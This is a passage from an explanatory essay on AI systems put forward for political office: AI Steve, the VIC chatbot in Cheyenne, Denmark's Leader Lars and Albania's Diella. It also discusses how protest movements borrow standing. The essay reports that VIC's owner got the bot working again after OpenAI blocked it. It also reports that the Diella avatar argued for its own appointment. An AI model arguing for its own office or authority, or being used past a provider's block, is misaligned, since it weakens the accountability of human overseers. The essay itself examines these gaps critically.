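| AI Steve, Britain, July 2024 | Steve Endacott, businessman | 179 votes (0.3%) | The most votes in Brighton Pavilion, where the winner had 28,809 |
| VIC, Wyoming, August 2024 | Victor Miller, Cheyenne resident | 327 votes (3%) | A place in the top two in the primary for mayor |
| Leader Lars of the Synthetic Party, Denmark, 2022 | An artists' collective and a technology foundation | About a dozen signatures | Just over 20,000 signatures to get on the ballot |
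| Diella, Albania, September 2025 | Edi Rama, prime minister | Appointment as a minister | The prime minister's choice and a presidential decree |

AI Steve was a chatbot that could talk with thousands of constituents at once and turn their suggestions into policies. Panels of local people would then score the policies, and Endacott promised to vote in Parliament as they wished. This was legal because Endacott himself was the candidate and would have been the member of Parliament. He got very few votes, but so do most independents in British elections, so the result is weak evidence of whether voters objected to the AI in particular.

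VIC (Virtual Integrated Citizen) was a customized version of ChatGPT. Miller said that if he became mayor of Cheyenne, VIC would make every decision, while he would attend meetings and sign documents. Wyoming's secretary of state, Chuck Gray, objected that a chatbot can't run for office because it isn't a qualified voter. Local officials let Miller stay on the ballot as the human candidate. OpenAI also blocked the bot under its policy on political campaigning, though Miller soon had it working again. If Miller had won, OpenAI, a California company, could have interrupted the mayor's work by closing an account. Voters could have held only Miller responsible for bad decisions, even if VIC had made all of them.

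Denmark's Synthetic Party, which was partly an art project, had a chatbot called Leader Lars as its figurehead. Its makers trained it on the publications of Danish fringe parties since 1970, hoping to represent the many citizens who don't vote. Leader Lars could not legally sit in parliament, so human members would have had to carry out its program. People could chat with it on Discord, but persuading them to sign for the party was apparently much harder. In 2022 the party had about a dozen signatures, less than a thousandth of what it needed to run.

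### Albania's AI minister

Diella is the only one of the four that received an official title. It began in January 2025 as an assistant on Albania's government website, where it helped people get documents. In September, Rama named it minister for public procurement and said it would make government contracts free of corruption.

Albania's constitution requires ministers to be eligible to sit in parliament, which means they must be adult citizens. The opposition called the virtual minister's appointment unconstitutional. The president's decree largely avoided the question by making Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister. The 140-seat parliament approved the cabinet with 82 votes while the opposition protested. In a video shown to members, the avatar defended its appointment by arguing that the constitution mentions duties and accountability but not flesh and blood.

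This argument is weakest on accountability. Nobody can question an avatar under oath, fine it or vote it out. If Diella's software gave a contract to the wrong company, a losing bidder would have to challenge the officials who ran the tender, and voters could punish only Rama. In December 2025, Albanian prosecutors had the head of the state agency that developed Diella put under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. The accusations were about people, not the software, but a minister meant to remove human corruption from procurement still depends on the people who build it and choose its data.

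Rama got around the eligibility rule because he was already prime minister and had a parliamentary majority. Diella had some record of handling documents but none of awarding contracts, and it had no voters of its own. An outsider with a better procurement system could not have made that system a minister.

### Borrowed standing

A newcomer with few supporters or no record can probably reach office fastest by borrowing an established person's standing. This worked within days in Nepal and Bangladesh. The twelve in the invented city could ask a retired judge to chair a water board and have the council appoint her. Residents who have never heard of the twelve might then accept the watering ban because they trust her.

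The disadvantage for the protesters was that Karki could overrule them. She owed them her nomination, but once she took office, officials obeyed her and not the server's moderators. What a movement gets for backing someone depends largely on whether that person can manage without it. Karki had no troops or party, and she had publicly promised to leave office. Randrianirina had a loyal unit and needed the young protesters mainly at the start, when their anger at Rajoelina made his takeover look like a rescue.

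Protesters can threaten to return to the streets, as a 23-year-old spokesperson in Madagascar did when speaking to Reuters. This threat weakens as people go back to work. The twelve's threat would last longer because they could switch off the software that runs the buses. But stranded residents would probably blame the twelve, and the judge could then ask the council to find another supplier.

A movement can also lend its standing to others. In Serbia, student-backed leaders defeated President Aleksandar Vučić's side in October 2026 after two years of peaceful protests, according to The Kathmandu Post's *After Vucic defeat, Serbia waits to see how student-backed leaders will govern* (2026). The students had become well known and trusted enough for their endorsement to help others win. They earned that trust in public over those two years, which is longer than the twelve have existed.
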